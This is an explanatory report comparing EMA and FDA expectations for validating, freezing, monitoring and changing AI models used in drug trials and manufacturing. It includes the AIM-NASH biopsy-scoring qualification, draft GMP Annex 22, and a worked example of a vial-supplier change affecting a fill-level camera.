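When one outcome is much more common than the other, a useless model can have higher accuracy than a useful one. The EMA warns about this class imbalance and prefers measures that it doesn't distort, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient. This coefficient is calculated from the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.

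Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the first model, this is (8 × 970 − 20 × 2) / √(28 × 10 × 990 × 972), or about 0.47. A perfect model would score 1. The measure still depends somewhat on how common the event is. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had a reaction, a model with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would score about 0.79. Sponsors should therefore be wary of comparing scores from different populations.

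None of these figures shows how uncertain the result is. The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The model found 8 of 10 reactions, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity, using the Wilson method, is about 49% to 94%, and the model might miss about half of all reactions or very few. If it had found 80 of 100, the interval would be about 71% to 87%, but at the same reaction rate the sponsor would need 10,000 patients to observe 100 reactions.

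Hussein Ezzeldin, a policy adviser at the FDA, said in June 2026 that AI models are good at finding patterns but "not good at finding rare events" (reported by Eglovitch).

### AIM-NASH, a tool that both agencies accepted

AIM-NASH is the first AI tool that either agency has qualified for use in drug development. It scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists score these biopsies for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swelling of damaged cells) and scarring, and they often disagree. The tool, made by PathAI, uses one neural network to mark these features on an image of the biopsy and another to turn the marks into scores.

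The EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, according to the EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). The FDA (2025) announced its decision on 8 December. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020, so the American process took nearly six years.

The contexts of use are similar. The EMA accepts the tool as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, for selecting patients and for measuring outcomes, including the primary endpoint. It also specifies which scanner to use. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the tool can be used in the same phases in the US to select patients and to measure endpoints for accelerated approval, a faster route that relies on early signs of benefit.

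Both agencies leave the final decision to the pathologist, who reviews the image and accepts or rejects the tool's scores. The tool should therefore have less influence than a model that scores biopsies without a pathologist.

The main validation study tested how well pathologists scored cases with the tool's help. PathAI enrolled 1,501 cases from three earler drug trials, and panels of expert pathologists gave each case a reference score. Eight other pathologists then scored cases without the tool, and six scored them with it. Each case had at least three unassisted readings and one assisted reading. PathAI compared both sets of scores with the reference using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The kappa for assisted scores could be at most 0.1 lower than the kappa for unassisted scores.

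| Feature | Kappa with AIM-NASH | Kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The tool met the target for all four features. It clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning but, as the EMA acknowledged, made almost no difference for fat and scarring.

The tool's greater advantage is consistency. When PathAI scanned the same slides on three days, the tool alone gave matching scores 93% to 96% of the time. With scans from three sites, its scores matched 85% to 91% of the time. Pairs of pathologists agreed on 45% to 70% of cases.

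The EMA questioned the study's small number of mild cases, since fewer than 1% had no scarring. It also asked whether individual pathologists were the right comparison, because trials often use a consensus of several. In a further analysis against such a consensus, the assisted scores were slightly worse but still within the margin of 0.1.

One part of the validation failed. The tool shows pathologists coloured maps of the features it has detected, and PathAI asked three experts to check them. The lower bound of the confidence interval for the maps' success rate had to stay above 85%. For ballooning, the maps correctly showed the feature 87% of the time, but the lower bound was 83%. The EMA concluded that the study had formally missed its aim, but accepted the maps because the pathologist also examines the biopsy directly.

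That reasoning depends on how independent the pathologist is. According to the EMA, the validation study's procedure for rejecting a score applied when the pathologist disagreed with it by two or more points. Ballooning is scored from 0 to 2, so the procedure would apply only to the largest possible disagreement.

The biopsies also came from completed trials, whereas the reflection paper recommends testing on newly collected data for a primary endpoint. PathAI had at least frozen the model's parameters before validation began.

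Once a tool is qualified, later sponsors don't have to repeat this work. The EMA can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications. In the US, any drug programme can use the tool within its qualified context of use, as Reuters reported. PathAI (2025) says sponsors won't have to resubmit the data behind it.

### The call for practical examples

The FDA's draft has no worked example of this kind. Its two hypothetical cases, Drug A and Drug B, stop at step 3, before the sponsor has to show anything about the model. The FDA explains that the right evidence depends on details of each development programme that a hypothetical example can't capture. Companies were not satisfied with this, and in June 2026 Anindita Saha said, "We heard loud and clear that industry wants practical examples and practical use cases," according to Eglovitch.

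The FDA's explanation is a weak reason to give no example, though it does justify not treating one as a template. The Drug A and Drug B examples also leave out most details of a real programme, but they still make the risk ratings much easier to understand.

AIM-NASH partly fills the gap, because the EMA has published the study designs, the targets and its reasons for accepting a missed target. But many sponsors will reuse that tool, which justifies years of validation. A company with a model for a single trial presumably needs to do less, but can't tell from AIM-NASH how much less. Even a hypothetical plan for Drug A would help if it stated how many reactions the test data should include and the lowest acceptable lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity.

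## What happens when a model changes?

A model can pass all its tests and later give worse answers, even if nobody has altered it. One cause is data drift. If a laboratory buys an analyser that reads liver enzymes slightly high, Drug A's model may overestimate the risk to participants whose blood it tests. Developers can also change a model by retraining it on new data, which may improve its average performance but make it worse for some patients. Updates to the surrounding software or hardware can also affect a model's results, for instance if a new version of a program shrinks images differently before the model analyses them.

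Such problems can be hard to see in individual results. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated production problems at a European drug company by risk. Quality staff approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had never given one site a high rating, though some of that site's problems deserved one. The tool had learned from data from a factory that makes sterile products, so it looked for words such as "sterile", but the other site did packaging. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

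### Frozen models in pivotal trials

If a model transforms, analyses or interprets trial data, the EMA treats it as part of the statistical analysis. In a late-stage trial, the sponsor therefore has to describe it in the statistical analysis plan, which sets out in advance how the results will be analysed. Before the sponsor locks the database and learns who received the drug, it should freeze and document both the model and the steps that prepare the data. A frozen model's parameters no longer change in response to new data.

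The EMA doesn't accept incremental learning, where a model keeps updating on new data while in use, in pivotal trials. A sponsor that wants to modify the model during the trial has to contact the regulator to amend the plan. If the sponsor makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the EMA considers the results post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

Suppose the model that scores liver scarring kept learning, and by each participant's second biopsy it scored the same amount of scarring 0.2 points lower than it had at the first. Everyone would appear to improve by 0.2 points. In a randomised trial, the placebo group would appear to improve too, so comparing the groups would cancel out most of the error. In a trial without a control group, the apparent improvement would look like an effect of the drug.

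Changes after unblinding are more dangerous, because a sponsor could try several versions of the model and keep the one that makes the drug look best. But the EMA's wording also covers honest corrections. If a sponsor discovers after unblinding that its software had been cropping one hospital's images, fixing the fault would make the analysis post hoc, unless the sponsor had already set out in the plan how to handle such faults.

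The same requirements may apply to studies a company must carry out as a condition of its licence. The EMA also asks for special care with software that guides doctors on who should get a drug or how much to give. An update that recommends higher doses for older patients could count as a change to the approved dosage, which regulators would have to evaluate first. Doctors also need a fallback treatment strategy in case the software fails.

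### Models that learn from side-effect reports

The EMA is more flexible about pharmacovigilance. Companies may use incremental learning to classify side-effect reports, score their severity and detect signals, which are patterns that suggest a new risk. They remain responsible for validating and monitoring the model, documenting its performance and including the model in their pharmacovigilance system.

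This seems reasonable, because reports keep arriving for years and their content changes. A model frozen in 2019 would not have been trained on any report that mentioned covid-19. But a model that keeps learning can also reinforce its own mistakes, for example if busy staff accept its incorrect "not serious" ratings without much thought and it then learns from them. The EMA doesn't specify how often a company should revalidate a model that may change slightly every day.

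### Monitoring and suspension

Freezing a model doesn't prevent data drift, so the EMA expects sponsors to monitor models in use and define thresholds for acceptable performance. Sponsors can check performance by having people classify a sample of the data, or by running the model on test data from an external quality control programme.

The EMA doesn't suggest a sample size, though the sample size matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a company checks 100 outputs a month and investigates if fewer than 90 are correct. If the model is still 95% accurate, this rule will raise a false alarm in about 1% of months. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the rule will detect the problem in about 90% of months. With a much smaller sample, the company would have to accept more false alarms or miss more declines.

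For uses with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, sponsors should also re-evaluate performance after any "non-trivial" change to the supporting software or hardware, including other programs the model depends on. The EMA doesn't define "non-trivial". A sponsor could keep a fixed set of test cases and run them after every update, which would often take less work than debating whether a change is non-trivial.

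Every model needs a risk management plan, especially if no person checks its output. The plan should cover:

- how the model is likely to fail, and what a wrong answer would lead to
- how the sponsor will detect and correct failures
- what would trigger suspension or retirement of the model, and how to carry it out.

The last point is easy to neglect. A factory that has dismissed its human inspectors can't simply switch off the camera that replaced them.

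### How the FDA handles models that stay in use

The FDA says it typically assesses locked data and information that a model produced at one point in time. Its draft has no rule like the EMA's against incremental learning in pivotal trials. The draft focuses on models that remain in use for years, with manufacturing as the main example. The FDA adds that models used after approval may need similar care.

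The FDA calls this work life cycle maintenance. It warns that AI models can be very sensitive to changes in their inputs and that some are "self-evolving", meaning that they adapt without human intervention. It tells sponsors to anticipate such changes, as well as intentional ones, and to identify and evaluate them. For a manufacturer, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer monitors the model's performance continually, with more oversight for riskier models.
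2. If the model changes, or a change in production could affect it, the manufacturer evaluates the change through the factory's existing change management system.
3. The manufacturer judges the impact from the model risk and from how much performance has changed.
4. If necessary, it repeats parts of the credibility plan, which may include retraining and retesting the model.
5. If the change affects the model's performance, the manufacturer reports it to the FDA under the rules for changes to approved drugs.

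The rules in step 5 classify changes by their potential to harm the product. Companies need approval before they distribute a drug made with a major change, but they can describe a minor one in an annual report. The FDA says the reporting route for a change to a model can depend on how much the change affects the model's performance and the product's quality.

The factory should keep a detailed maintenance plan that lists the model's performance measures, how often the factory will check them and what will trigger a retest. If the model is specific to one product or process, the marketing application should include a summary of the plan.

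Sponsors can also agree on future changes with regulators in advance, using tools from Q12, a guideline of the international harmonisation body ICH. One tool is a list of "established conditions", the parts of a manufacturing process that a sponsor can't change without telling the regulator. Another is a comparability protocol, which describes a future change and the tests the sponsor will run to show that the product is still as good. A sponsor's proposed established conditions might include the minimum share of underfilled vials that its camera must catch, but not the number of layers in the neural network. The FDA could then agree that the sponsor may retrain the network without a prior submission, as long as the camera still catches that minimum share.

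The EU has similar tools. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), the EMA's Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its group of manufacturing inspectors, says the revised EU rules on changes to medicines give these tools a legal basis. But the EMA's reflection paper doesn't connect them to AI, so a sponsor would have to propose using them for AI.

### Europe's draft Annex 22

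The reflection paper covers manufacturing only briefly because the EU was revising its manufacturing rules separately. On 7 July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a new annex about AI, as RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported. The EMA's inspectors group had written the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates.

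The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications manufacturers should not use:

- dynamic models, which keep learning during use
- probabilistic models, which may give different outputs for identical inputs
- generative AI, including large language models.

Manufacturers may use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable. They may retrain a model for critical work, as long as they freeze and assess the new version before using it.

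A manufacturer must put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. After any change, it must consider whether to retest the model and fully justify any decision not to. It should also monitor the model's performance and its inputs, since the inputs may drift before anyone notices mistakes. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well that process worked.

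The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The main objection was to banning whole technologies. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many commenters wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is and what controls are in place. Others asked for a section on training data and bias.

The objection is stronger for probabilistic models than for dynamic ones. A manufacturer can run a probabilistic model many times on the same images and measure how much its answers vary, but it can't test the future versions of a model that keeps learning. The draft also excludes language models by name. This ban is broader than its reasoning supports, because developers can freeze these models and make their output much more repeatable.

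The EMA has taken the criticism seriously. Cuddy told Cell & Gene that the drafting group would consider basing the rules on a model's impact instead of on whether it is probabilistic. The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included how to validate adaptive models, whether safeguards still work after a model is retrained, and whether some decisions are too critical for such models whatever the safeguards.

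EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of giving the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter of 2026. In February, the agency said it expected a final document by the end of the year, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

### How the two drafts compare

The FDA draft and the PIC/S text would give a manufacturer with factories in both markets different instructions:

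| | FDA draft guidance | Draft Annex 22, critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Models that learn during use | Possible, if the manufacturer evaluates the changes | Not allowed |
| Generative AI | No separate rule | Not allowed |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, in proportion to risk | Regular checks of performance and input drift |
| Retesting after a change | Depends on the change and its impact | Required unless the manufacturer can justify not needing it |
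| Minimum performance | None stated | At least as good as the process replaced |
| Reporting changes to the regulator | Yes, if they affect the model's performance | Not covered; other EU rules apply |

The difference between the EU and US on models that keep learning may matter less than it appears to in the table. A US manufacturer that has to identify and evaluate every change a model makes to itself may find it simpler to keep the model frozen and retrain it occasionally, which draft Annex 22 also allows.

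The final texts could also move closer together. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that two FDA staff members sit on the Annex 22 drafting group. Potter's account of a regulators' panel in April 2026 also suggests that European inspectors expect models to change. Kevin O'Donnell of the Irish medicines regulator thought it highly likely there that AI models would need updating over time, and that companies would have to update their change management systems too.

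### A new glass supplier

The following case is the author's own application of the two drafts. The manufacturer of Drug B, the injectable medicine whose fill level a camera checks, starts buying vials from another supplier. The camera, software and frozen model stay the same.

The old vials have an inner diameter of 22 mm. If they are simple cylinders, 10 ml of liquid reaches a height of 26.3 mm. The new vials have the same outer diameter, but their walls are 0.2 mm thicker, so the same 10 ml reaches 27.3 mm. A model trained on the old vials would read this as about 10.4 ml. It might reject good vials as overfilled, which would at least attract attention. But it would pass a new vial containing only 9.64 ml, because the liquid would reach the old 10 ml mark.

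The laboratory check on a sample from each batch might not reveal the problem, because the filling machine still puts the right amount in nearly every vial. Staff would have to compare the measured volumes with the camera's readings for the same vials.

In the EU, draft Annex 22 specifically covers changes to "physical objects the model is using as input", so the manufacturer would have to record the new glass as a change and decide whether to retest. It could hardly justify skipping the test when a difference in wall thickness affects the reading.

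The manufacturer would then update its description of the vials the model can handle and write a test plan. The test needs new vials that nobody has used to train the model, with correct, low and high fills. To show with 95% confidence that the camera catches at least 99% of badly filled vials, the manufacturer could test 299 badly filled vials, and the camera would have to catch every one (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). Normal production yields few bad vials, so staff would probably have to misfill some on purpose. If the model fails, the manufacturer can retrain it on the new glass, freeze it and test it on another set of vials.

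**In the US**, the FDA's draft covers manufacturing changes that may affect a model, though it doesn't specifically mention physical inputs. The manufacturer would assess the new glass through its change management system, taking into account the medium model risk and any loss of performance. If a comparison with measured volumes showed no loss, the manufacturer might need to do little more than record the result. Here the readings are wrong, so it would repeat the relevant parts of the credibility plan, probably with much the same retraining and testing as in Europe.

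The manufacturer would also have to report the change to the FDA if it affects the model's performance. A comparability protocol could have settled this earlier, for example by allowing the manufacturer to retrain the model for new glass without a prior submission if the retrained model passes the 299-vial test. In either market, the new vials may need a separate notification or approval.

A camera that kept learning might adjust to the new glass by itself, which seems to favor the FDA's more permissive approach. But if it learned by treating the most common fill level as correct, it would also adjust to a filling machine that was slowly starting to underfill every vial. The manufacturer would still need measured volumes to tell new glass from underfilling.
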